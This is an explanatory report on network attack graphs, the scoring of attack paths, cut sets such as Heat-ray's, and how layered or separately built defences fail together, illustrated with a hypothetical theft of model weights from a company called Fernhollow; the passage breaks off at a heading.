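In practice, many states can't occur or don't lead to the goal. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, reports a test of Sheyner's method on five computers and eight kinds of exploit (an attack that takes advantage of a weakness). Describing each state took 229 yes/no values, which allows roughly 10⁶⁹ states. The finished graph had only 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, but it took two hours to produce. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, by Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), reports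 another test on ten computers with five weaknesses each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges, too many for anyone to read.

Many paths in such graphs differ only in the order of unrelated steps. Phillips and Swiler had already tried to remove these duplicates. This helped, but the number of states could still grow exponentially.

### Assuming attackers never lose ground

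In 2002, Ammann and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that attacks are monotonic, meaning that no action by the attacker ever prevents another. Once a condition the attacker needs is true, it stays true. The order of unrelated steps then doesn't matter, so instead of tracking whole states, the program only has to record, for each condition, whether the attacker can ever make it true and which steps do so. The test with 229 yes/no values would need at most 229 nodes.

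The method works outwards from the start set. The first layer contains everything the attacker can achieve with one step, the second everything that takes a chain of two, and so on until nothing new appears. At Fernhollow, the weights are in the fourth layer. With A conditions and E possible steps, the computation grows at most in proportion to A² × E.

A second search then runs backwards from the goal and keeps only the steps that contribute to it. Ammann and colleagues tried this on a variant of the database example with 60 conditions and 30 possible steps. Only 8 steps were part of any attack that reached the goal, and they formed three chains, one of which would not set off the alarm. Each chain was minimal, meaning the attacker couldn't leave out any step. Finding a minimal attack is quick, but finding the one with the fewest steps overall is NP-complete, like repairing a merger in Gong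 and Qian's work.

The assumption is not strictly true. Ammann and colleagues discuss an attack that relays traffic through a computer and occupies one of its connection points, which the attacker then can't use for a second relay. In another attack, the attacker repairs the weakness they came through, to keep rivals out. Ammann and colleagues argue that neither case matters much, since a clever attacker can switch back and forth between two relays, and one who is already inside no longer needs the weakness. In more than a year of describing exploits for a model checker, their laboratory had found none for which the assumption was less plausible than for these two. That is reasonable evidence for the exploits they studied, which came from courses for penetration testers, but they acknowledge that it is no guarantee.

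The assumption fails when an attack uses up something it needs later. Suppose an attacker steals a single-use login code that could open either the vault or the firewall's settings, but must open both to steal the weights. A monotonic graph would contain a path to the weights because it treats the code as reusable. A graph of states could record that the code had been used.

Defenders can also take away what an attacker has gained, but Ammann and colleagues chose not to model an attacker getting caught. If Fernhollow's security team had noticed the phishing and disconnected Ines's laptop within a minute, the attacker might never have fetched the key. The monotonic graph would be the same however long the team took to respond.

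Ignoring losses can add paths that an attacker couldn't follow, but it can't hide a path that the same rules would otherwise allow. This is the safer error for someone trying to find every open path, although checking the false paths takes time.

### Attack graphs from logic

The rules above for Fernhollow resemble those of MulVAL, a program introduced by Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005). MulVAL uses Datalog, a simple programming language made up of facts and if-then rules. The 2005 version had 24 rules describing general methods of attack, so a newly discovered weakness usually required a new fact but no change to the rules. MulVAL first derives everything an attacker could read or change. It then compares the result with a policy that lists who may do what, and reports any access the policy doesn't allow.

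Ou and colleagues tried the 2005 version on part of a real network with 700 users. A scanner found four software flaws on the workstations, but only one led to a policy violation. An attacker could exploit that one from outside, while the other three required an account on the machine, which only trusted users had. The administrators fixed the first flaw and left the other three, because fixing them would have meant restarting the machines. Judging each flaw alone would have given them no basis for this choice. But the conclusion depended on the rules, which treated trusted users as safe. With Fernhollow's phishing rule added, an attacker could have taken over a trusted user's account, and the other three flaws would have mattered too.

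An administrator can also add imaginary facts, the reverse of the deletions at Fernhollow, to check whether the network would stay secure if someone discovered a new flaw in any one of its programs. For 1,000 computers and 20 kinds of software, MulVAL took 12 seconds to try each flaw alone and 273 seconds to try every pair.

This speed is possible because a rule with v blanks can be filled in at most kᵛ ways when the network has k names. As the network grows, k increases but v stays the same, so this limit is polynomial in k. In MulVAL's most demanding rule, only two blanks depend on the size of the network, namely the computer the attacker already controls and the one they want to reach. A network of N computers therefore needs at most on the order of N² derivation steps. Going from 1,000 computers to 1,001 adds 2,001 pairs of computers, whereas adding one yes/no condition can double the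 number of states.

The original MulVAL could detect a violation quickly but had trouble listing every path that led to it, because even a graph with few nodes can contain a huge number of paths. If an attack has ten stages and the attacker can choose among three steps at each, the graph contains 30 steps but 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. Ou's group ran into this problem when they used MulVAL to list the paths in a real network of 20 machines.

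In 2006, Ou and colleagues changed the program to record each use of a rule and join the records into one graph, so that paths could share steps. This graph, which they call a logical attack graph, shows why an attack is possible, while a graph of states shows how it could unfold. They generated logical graphs for simulated networks of 1,000 fully connected computers on an ordinary PC with 1 gigabyte of memory, which the largest cases nearly filled. In a direct comparison, the running time of Sheyner's program grew exponentially. That program ran on a slower machine, which could explain a constant gap between the two programs but not the exponential growth.

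Sharing steps can introduce circular reasoning into a graph. Suppose Fernhollow's build servers kept a copy of the build key. An attacker who controlled the servers could then read the key, and an attacker with the key can control the servers. The graph would show two ways to get the key, one through Ines and one through the servers. But the second is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the key, so taking Ines off the reader list would still break the path. Ou and colleagues described a test for removing such arrows but left it for later work. Until someone applies that test, a person who counts the arrows into a condition may overestimate the attacker's options.

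### Where the facts come from

MulVAL gets most of its facts automatically. A scanner on each computer looks for known flaws and lists the programs that accept connections. A public database supplies the effect of each flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it remotely. A firewall management tool can turn firewall and router settings into a list of which computers may contact which others. The 2005 version could handle 84 percent of the flaws that had formal descriptions for the Red Hat Linux operating system.

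None of this would have been enough at Fernhollow, where the attacker didn't exploit a software flaw. In *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs*, Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák (2022) extended the approach to phishing and user accounts. They kept MulVAL as the engine but wrote new rules based on a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and tested them on a realistic phishing case. The rules also include countermeasures. Under one rule, an attacker can guess an account's password only if the organisation has neither a strong password policy nor multifactor login. Much of the information about computers and accounts can come from equipment inventories, network monitoring and system logs, but the rules are harder to automate, and the researchers wrote theirs by hand.

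Fernhollow would also need its vault's reader list and its cloud permissions, both of which it could export from the systems that enforce them. The location of the weights is a bigger problem, because in MulVAL an administrator types in where each important piece of data is stored. If the team that made the backup didn't tell anyone, fact 7 would be missing and the program would find no path to the weights. Searching every bucket for files that look like weights could reduce this risk, since terabytes of weights are hard to overlook.

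### Larger graphs

Some researchers still prefer graphs of states for their detail, and use bigger computers to produce them. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, divided the work among several machines in a university computing cluster. For a test network of 150 computers, a fifth of them vulnerable, the graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges and took up 13.5 gigabytes.

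With two machines and 40 parallel threads on each, the job took about 137 seconds. Exploring the states took 66 of those seconds, and doubling the number of threads roughly halved that time. Merging the two halves of the graph and removing duplicates took another 69. Adding a third and a fourth machine made the whole job slower, because each had to send its part of the graph to the first for merging. Li and Hale suggest leaving the parts separate where possible, or merging them in stages. For now, the extra machines mainly help by adding memory, since the graph was too large for many single computers.

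Li and Hale argue that logical graphs can also overwhelm a single PC when the network is large enough. But extra hardware helps much more with logical graphs. A cluster four times as powerful can at best handle a network twice as large if the work grows with the square of the number of computers, but only two more conditions if the work doubles with each independent condition.

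## How are attack paths scored and cut, and what do the graphs leave out?

A plain attack graph shows whether an attacker can reach the goal, but not how likely the attacker is to succeed or which path to close first. Organisations need to know both because they can rarely close every path at once. Patches arrive late, changes cost money, and staff need some of the access that attackers would use. Researchers have therefore added probabilities to the graphs and developed ways to choose which steps to remove.

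### Scores for steps and paths

In 2008, Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, gave each step an individual score, p. This is the fraction of attackers who can and will take the step once everything it needs is in place. They then calculated a cumulative score, P, which is the fraction of all attackers who get that far. The calculation needs two rules:

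- **A step that needs conditions c₁ and c₂:** P(step) = p(step) × P(c₁) × P(c₂)
- **A condition that either step a or step b can produce:** P(condition) = P(a) + P(b) − P(a) × P(b)

The subtraction in the second rule keeps attackers who could take both steps from being counted twice. In one example, 80 percent of attackers can make a server trust their machine, and 90 percent of those can then log in to it, so the share who can get in this way is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Ten percent of all attackers could enter through a flaw in a different service. The share who can get in by at least one of these routes is 0.72 + 0.1 − (0.72 × 0.1) = 0.748.

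Under these rules, a path becomes less likely to succeed with each added step. If an attack takes five steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3.1 percent of the time (0.5⁵). But a large network may contain many such paths. With 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰⁰, or about 96 percent.

Both figures assume independence, as Wang and colleagues did, leaving later work to remove the assumption. Real paths usually share steps. At Fernhollow, for instance, every path to the backup would pass through the build servers, however many engineers an attacker could phish. The table gives the chance of success when 100 five-step paths share some steps and the remaining steps are independent.

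| Steps that all 100 paths share | Chance that at least one path works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% |
| 1 | 49.9% |
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% |

A single shared step halves the result, because an attacker who fails at that step fails on every path. The 96 percent figure also depends on the attacker trying all 100 paths without getting caught.

The figure for a single path can also be wrong, and the error usually makes it too low. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled enough to succeed at every step and the other half fail at every step. Each step still has a 50 percent success rate, but the full path succeeds 50 percent of the time, not 3.1 percent.

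### Bayesian attack graphs

One way to handle shared steps is to turn the attack graph into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain events. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that lead into it. A program can use the tables to calculate the probability of any event without treating related events as independent.

*Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a small part of one graph, where two branches start from the same point and meet again later. The simple rules give a probability of 0.7795 for the meeting point, which is higher than the exact value of 0.7104 because they count the shared starting point once for each branch.

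A Bayesian network can also work backwards from evidence. Suppose Ines and Tomas each have a 10 percent chance of falling for a phishing message, and an attacker who controls either laptop always reaches the build servers. If there is no other way in, the chance that an intruder reaches the servers is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01, or 19 percent. If the security team finds an intruder there, the chance that Ines's laptop is compromised rises from 10 percent to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53 percent. If the team then discovers that the attacker took over Tomas's laptop, the chance for Ines's laptop falls back to 10 percent.

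Exact calculation becomes slow as graphs grow. In tests by Matthews and colleagues, an exact method took about as long on a graph of 24 nodes as their approximate method took on one of 11,500. The approximate answers differed from the exact ones by an average of 0.011, but this comparison covered only graphs of up to 26 nodes.

### Why cycles cause trouble

Attack graphs often contain cycles, but a Bayesian network can't, because the probability of each event must come from earlier events. Matthews and colleagues generated attack graphs for three realistic test networks of 10 to 15 computers, and all three had cycles.

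The copy of the build key imagined earlier on Fernhollow's build servers would create one. Suppose 40 percent of attackers get the key by phishing Ines, and half of those who have the key take over the servers. If x is the share of attackers who get the key, a careless analyst might combine the two sources like this:

x = 0.4 + 0.5x − 0.4 × 0.5x

The solution is about 0.57, but the right answer is 0.4, because the copy gives the key to nobody new.

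Wang and colleagues avoid the error by counting each attacker only on their first arrival. To score the key, they delete every arrow that leaves it and anything attackers can then no longer reach, and apply the usual rules to the rest of the graph. In this example, that removes the servers and leaves only the 40 percent.

Permanently deleting the arrow from the servers to the key would fail if attackers had another way onto the servers. Suppose 10 percent could get in through an unpatched flaw. Some attackers would then reach the servers first and find the key there, while others would get the key first and use it to enter the servers. Counting first arrivals gives the key a score of 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.46 and the servers a score of 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28, and each calculation needs an arrow that the other leaves out.

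Matthews and colleagues build this kind of counting into their program, so the graph keeps all its arrows. Deleting arrows to simplify the calculation could hide a real path when an analyst later adds a newly discovered flaw. The program took about 155 minutes in the worst case they tested, a graph of 15,000 nodes with cycles everywhere.

### Cut sets and choke points

A cut set is a set of steps or conditions whose removal breaks every path to the target. A minimum cut is the smallest such set, or the easiest to remove overall if some steps or conditions are harder to remove than others. A choke point is a step or condition that every path passes through, so removing it alone breaks them all.

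Fernhollow could break the paths through its engineers by removing each engineer from the vault's reader list and giving them a supervised way to make repairs. Suppose this takes one day's work per engineer, while limiting the build role to the buckets that builds use takes three days, however many engineers there are. Changing the engineers' access takes less work if only Ines and Tomas are on the list, but with ten engineers it would take ten days, so limiting the role would be quicker.

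If each step needs only one earlier step, a computer can find the cheapest cut quickly, even in a very large graph. The problem is harder when steps have several preconditions or when one repair affects many steps. The general problem is NP-complete, so programs for large networks usually look for a good cut without trying to prove it is the best.

*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a NIST report by Singhal and Ou (2011), includes an example with three paths from a workstation to full control of a database server. Two go through a file server, and a firewall change could block either one. The third goes straight to the database server, so it would stay open after both changes. All three paths end with the same flaw on the database server, so fixing that flaw would block them all.

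The attacker would still have an ordinary user's access to the database server. Cuts close to the target often leave an attacker in control of much else, as at Fernhollow. A defender who worries about more than one asset may prefer a larger cut further from the target.

### Heat-ray and chains of stolen logins

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a paper from Microsoft, provides the largest measured example, which it calls an identity snowball attack. When someone logs in to a machine, the machine typically stores a digital ticket that lets it act for that person. An attacker who controls the machine can use the ticket to take over any other machine that the person administers. The attacker then finds other users' tickets there, or waits for those users to log in, and repeats the process. The attack needs no flaw in the login system, which works as designed.

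Dunagan and colleagues collected 8.5 days of data from one organisation in March 2007. Their graph had about 198,000 machines, 92,000 accounts, 63,000 security groups and 4.5 million arrows. There were only four kinds of arrow: from a machine to an account that logged in there, from an account to a group it belongs to, from an account to a machine it administers, and from a group to a machine it administers. They say danger builds up across such a network because of "locally reasonable decisions" to grant privileges.

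An ordinary minimum cut was unsuitable because the researchers wanted to protect all the machines, not one valuable target. They used a sparsest cut, which looks for the lowest value of

cost of the removed arrows / number of pairs of machines they separate

In a network of 1,000 machines, removing one arrow might separate one machine from the other 999, which is 999 pairs. Removing ten might split the network in half and separate 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. The second cut separates about 25 times as many pairs per arrow, so the program chooses it.

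Some arrows can't be removed because people need the access to do their jobs. Heat-ray shows an administrator 900 possible changes at a time and learns from which ones they accept. If the administrator keeps an arrow, the program treats the drawbacks of removing it as greater than the benefit, and raises its estimate of the drawbacks of removing similar arrows. It then calculates a new set of proposals.

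The researchers ran ten rounds and judged the proposals by guidelines they had drawn up after working with the organisation's administrators. They found 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals practical. The whole process took less than three hours, although carrying out the changes would take longer.

To measure the effect, they picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to. Before any changes, an attacker starting from 981 of them could reach more than 1,000 others. The number of such starting machines fell to 453 after one round and 41 after ten, a reduction of 96 percent. The first round included some very effective repairs, such as removing administrative privileges from groups with thousands of members.

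Simpler rules did much worse. One rule ranked groups by their number of members multiplied by the number of machines they administered. It removed the privileges of 167 groups, seven more than Heat-ray did, but left more than 500 dangerous starting points. Another rule restricted powerful accounts to one machine each and left more than 770 of them. Applying both rules left more than 240. Judging each change by its effect on the whole graph was clearly better than judging groups and accounts by their size or power.

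Heat-ray's 96 percent figure describes paths in the graph, and the paper did not measure whether real attacks became rarer. The figure also counts only attacks that spread to more than 1,000 machines. Someone stealing model weights might need only three or four machines, so a company could match Heat-ray's result and still have an open path to the weights.

### BloodHound and Windows directories

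BloodHound, a program from the security company SpecterOps, applies the same idea to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts, groups and computers in a Windows network. It graphs who belongs to which group, who can control which account or machine, and where people are logged in. A user can then search for paths from an ordinary account to a powerful one. Attackers can run the same search, so defenders have a strong reason to run it first.

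In a report on managing attack paths, SpecterOps (2025) says the focus is almost always on restricting access to the most privileged identities. This is sensible for a Windows network, where a top administrator can control nearly everything. At Fernhollow, though, the attacker never needed to become a top administrator, so a search for paths to such accounts would miss the attacker's path unless somebody had also marked the weights as a target.

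A separate white paper from SpecterOps (2025) describes an intrusion by the group Storm-0501 as an identity snowball. The group repeatedly stole credentials and moved between machines until it had full administrative control of a Windows network, then crossed into the victim's cloud systems. SpecterOps argues that products for managing approved access could not have stopped this movement, because they don't track all the indirect relationships in the path. SpecterOps sells a competing product that does, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim fits what Dunagan and colleagues found.

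### Counting different weaknesses

Some measures avoid probabilities by counting what an attacker must overcome. The number of steps is a poor guide, because an attacker who can exploit a flaw on one machine can probably exploit it on the next. Mell, Shook and Harang (2017), in *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures*, therefore give each kind of weakness a colour and count colours. Their work, for NIST and the US Army Research Laboratory, uses two measures:

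- **Depth** is the smallest number of different colours on any path to the target. Defenders want it to be high.
- **Width** is the smallest number of colours whose removal breaks every path. Defenders want it to be low.

If an attacker must pass through three servers in a row, all with the same flaw, the path has three steps but a depth of only one. If the servers are instead side by side, each on a separate path to the target, there are three paths but a width of only one, because fixing that flaw everywhere closes them all. Repeated flaws therefore make a network easier to attack but can also make it easier to repair.

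Finding either number exactly is NP-hard, so Mell and colleagues used faster approximate methods, which they tested on large random networks and on models of industrial control systems. In slides on the work, they list strength as a third component of a good defence, alongside depth and width. Counting colours alone would give a trivial obstacle the same weight as a formidable one.

A related measure, k-zero-day safety, covers zero-days, which are flaws that defenders don't yet know about. It assumes that programs an attacker can contact may contain zero-days, and k is the smallest number of different ones the attacker would need to reach the target. A flaw used on several machines counts once. If k is 3, an attacker with only two zero-days can't reach the target within the model. An analyst can calculate k without estimating how likely anyone is to discover each flaw.

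Fernhollow's k is zero because its attacker needed no software flaw, known or unknown. If the company released the key only to the build servers, and an attacker on Ines's laptop had to break into those servers through an unknown flaw, k would rise to 1. But a flaw that takes a week to find counts the same as one that takes years, and a high k gives little assurance if the attacker can persuade an employee to hand over the weights.

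### Missing facts and unmeasured probabilities

These methods can score, cut and rank only the paths in their graphs. A graph might have left out the LastPass engineer's home computer because it didn't belong to the company, just as it might leave out an unrecorded backup at Fernhollow. Graphs based on scans for known software flaws also leave out undiscovered flaws unless somebody adds them as assumptions.

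Facts can also go out of date. Heat-ray collected some of its data through periodic scans, so it could miss recent changes to privileges. Dunagan and colleagues note that a compromised machine could report false settings. They reduced this problem by taking login records from the central login service, where a compromised machine couldn't alter them. The collected data needs protection too, because someone could use it to plan an attack on the organisation.

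Attack graphs need separate rules for human and physical steps. Sadlek and colleagues include people as assets that an attacker can control, alongside technologies and data, but an analyst still has to decide which kinds of persuasion to model. A rule for phishing doesn't cover bribery, threats or a stolen disk. For a physical step, the analyst may need facts about doors and keys that network scanners don't collect.

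Graphs can also include paths that no attacker could follow. A survey by Kaynar, cited by Sadlek and colleagues, found that graph programs can create unrealistic paths, for example by checking only whether one machine can contact another and simplifying how applications interact. Heat-ray deliberately assumes that people will keep logging in to the same machines, which makes some paths look more available than they are. Closing those paths may waste effort.

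The probabilities are the weakest input, because they mostly come from expert judgement or from scores designed for another purpose. Many researchers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates how serious individual software flaws are. Matthews and colleagues convert its rating of attack complexity into a probability: 0.71 for low complexity, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for high. These numbers are not based on counts of how often attackers succeed. Matthews and colleagues call the conversion a useful approximation but admit that it ignores much of what is known about each flaw.

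Abraham and Nair (2015), in *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs*, divide each flaw's CVSS score by the total for all the flaws available at that point. The result is the probability that the attacker exploits that flaw next. It is 1 if the flaw is the attacker's only option, and 0.5 if there is one other with the same score. Their model assumes the attacker eventually reaches the target, so it is better suited to studying the route than to estimating the chance of a breach.

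Small errors in the estimated chance of each step also compound along a path. An attack with five steps succeeds 3.1 percent of the time if each step has a 50 percent chance. At 40 percent per step the figure is 1.0 percent, and at 60 percent it is 7.8 percent. If an analyst's estimate for every step could be off by ten points either way, the highest estimate for the whole attack is nearly eight times the lowest.

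### Ranking repairs with wrong numbers

Defenders of attack graphs reply that a graph can still rank repairs when its absolute numbers are wrong. Singhal and Ou wanted a measure for comparisons, such as whether a network is more secure than it was yesterday or which of two configurations is safer. A security team deciding what to do next may not need to know whether the chance of theft is 3 percent or 8 percent.

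Sometimes the ranking doesn't depend on the probabilities. Limiting Fernhollow's build role breaks the paths through both Ines and Tomas, while taking Tomas off the reader list breaks only his. If both changes are practical, the first protects the weights at least as well, whatever the chance of phishing either engineer. In general, a repair that breaks every path another repair breaks protects the target at least as well. Heat-ray also relies on relative judgements, since its algorithm estimates which arrows matter most and doesn't calculate the exact value of the best cut.

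Rankings are less reliable when repairs break different paths, because an error in the estimated probabilities can change the order. Suppose one path has a single step with an estimated 30 percent chance of success, and another has two steps at 50 percent each, or 25 percent overall. The first path looks more urgent. But if the two steps actually succeed 60 percent of the time each, the second path has a 36 percent chance and should be fixed first.

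Rankings can also reverse over time. Abraham and Nair compare two flaws in Oracle's Java software. The first had a base score of 10.0, but no working attack code was known, so they multiplied it by 0.85 to get 8.5. The second had a base score of 8.6, but attack code was widely available, so it kept its full score and ranked higher. Once attack code for the first flaw appeared, its score would rise towards 10.0 and the order would change. A team using an old ranking could then fix the lower-scoring flaw first.

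Counting paths can also mislead. Sadlek and colleagues look for the countermeasures that remove the most attack paths, which is a reasonable start, but the benefit also depends on which paths remain. Suppose a repair removes 99 of 100 paths. If the paths are independent and each has a 3.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 96 percent to 3.1 percent. But if the remaining path is the easiest one and the attacker can find it, the repair may achieve very little.

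## Do layers of defense fail independently?

Organisations often protect a valuable asset with several layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. People who argue for layers often multiply their miss rates, much as the simplest path scores multiply the chances of successive steps. If three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

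This is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer missing an attack doesn't change the probability that the others will miss it.

Suppose that after the theft, Fernhollow puts three layers in front of the weights. The vault controls who gets keys, a new approval system controls who can run jobs on the build servers, and the storage service controls who can read the files. Each layer stops 90 percent of attackers. But all three rely on the same login system to identify who is making a request, and 5 percent of attackers take control of that system. Those attackers can pass every layer because they can log in as anyone.

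Each layer's own miss rate is still 10 percent. Five of those ten points come from the attackers who control the login system, so the other five must come from everyone else. If a layer misses a fraction m of the remaining attackers, then

0.05 + 0.95m = 0.10, so m = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526

If the layers are otherwise independent, the share of all attackers who pass all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501

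This is about 5 percent, or fifty times the figure from multiplication. Someone who tested each layer alone couldn't tell the two cases apart, because each layer would show a 10 percent miss rate in both. The difference appears only when the tester follows the same attackers through several layers. Of those who pass one layer, 53 percent pass a second, and of those who pass two, 95 percent pass the third.

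The table repeats the calculation for other shares of attackers, keeping each layer's miss rate at 10 percent.

| Attackers who control the login system | Attackers who pass three layers | Attackers who pass four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 2% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

A fourth layer cuts the risk tenfold if no attacker controls the login system, but barely reduces it if 5 percent of attackers do. Fernhollow would gain much more from protecting the login system. If Fernhollow knew only that each layer misses 10 percent of attacks, not how the misses overlap, it could safely claim only that the three existing layers together miss no more than 10 percent.

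### Common causes in industrial safety

Fernhollow's login system is a source of common-cause failure, like the flaw in Microsoft's token validation. Engineers first studied such failures in hardware, where, according to City St George's, a London university, there is now "a huge literature" on them. One of their standard tools is the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause and disable its duplicates too. If a component fails with probability q when someone needs it, the chance that it and one duplicate both fail is about

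βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million uses. If 10 percent of each pump's failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), such as a flood or a mistake by their shared maintenance crew, both fail together about once in 10,000 uses. Adding pumps makes it less likely that they all fail independently, but doesn't change the chance that a shared cause disables them all. At Fernhollow, β is 0.5 because the login system accounts for half of each layer's misses.

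The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model describes the same problem. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from mistakes by the people doing the work, and others from conditions that designers and managers created much earlier, such as a shortage of staff.

In this picture, a few more slices would make an accident very unlikely if the holes were scattered at random, but one decision can open holes in several slices. For example, a company that halves its security team may install patches late, review permissions less often and overlook alerts.

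Security designers have borrowed the idea of multiple barriers from industries such as these, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that evidence of how well different barriers work together is rare. Much of the theory comes from research on software reliability.

### Why separately built defences share weak spots

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system compares the results. This is meant to make the majority nearly always right, because the teams should make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that versions can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

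Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. This measures how difficult that input is. The argument then has three steps:

1. Pick two programmers separately and at random. For a given input x, the chance that both versions fail is θ(x)².
2. Nobody knows which input will come next, so average over all the inputs. The chance that both versions fail is E[θ²], where E means the average.
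3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much the values differ. Therefore

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In any realistic task, some inputs are harder than others, so two versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

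*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99 percent of use, and every version of the program handles it correctly. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58 percent of the time. If two versions failed independently, both would fail about 0.0034 percent of the time. But all the failures fall within the same 1 percent of use, so both fail 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times as often.

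The same reasoning applies to security products. Suppose that 10 percent of attacks are hard to detect, and that three companies separately build detectors. Each detector misses 55 percent of the hard attacks and 5 percent of the rest, which comes to 10 percent of all attacks. The share that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017

This is 17 times the 0.1 percent that independence would give, although the detectors share no login system, code or staff.

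### Building defences to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams worked in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams deliberately use different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

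The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all attacks use phishing and half exploit software flaws. Detector A misses 2 percent of the phishing attacks and 18 percent of the exploits, while detector B does the reverse. Both miss 10 percent overall. If the detectors fail independently within each kind of attack, the results are:

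| Pair of detectors | Phishing that both miss | Exploits that both miss | All attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with A's strengths | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| A and B | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

If the detectors in each pair failed independently across all attacks, 1 percent of attacks would get past both. The first pair misses more than that and the second misses less, although all the detectors have the same overall miss rate.

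A defender therefore shouldn't simply buy the two products with the best individual scores. The second product that differs most from the first isn't always the best choice either. Littlewood and colleagues point out that it might be so unreliable that two products of the first type would do better. They also report correlations that Littlewood and Miller calculated from two sets of experimental programs. One was positive and the other negative, but they describe the negative case as rather contrived. Defences can fail together less often than independent ones would, but a designer needs evidence to claim this.

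### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

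Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers used a different random set for each version, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. That is about 100 standard deviations from the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

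The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Programmers at both universities made these mistakes, so a shared course or teacher can't explain them. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, they gave similar answers, as the theory of varying difficulty would suggest.

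Versions that shared a fault didn't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version that had it, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. The rest of each program affected whether the fault caused a failure on a given input.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested only one problem and that the result might not extend to others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also had several of the shared faults.

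The experiment also gave some support to using multiple versions. Littlewood and colleagues report that all the possible groups of three versions, each deciding by majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as the single versions. All the controlled experiments they knew of had similar results. But some groups of three did considerably worse than some single versions.

It would take a lot of testing to show that a particular combination of layers is as good as multiplication suggests. According to Littlewood and colleagues, someone who wants to be 99 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses must see about 4,600 uses without a failure. To support its figure of 0.1 percent, Fernhollow would therefore need to launch about 4,600 realistic attacks without one getting through all three layers. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical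 Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for systems that people's lives depend on, because the required reliability can be so high.

Interest in N-version programming was long limited mainly to safety-critical systems because writing several versions of a program was expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people are now experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. How much this improves reliability will depend on whether the implementations fail on the same inputs.

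### Security products against real attacks

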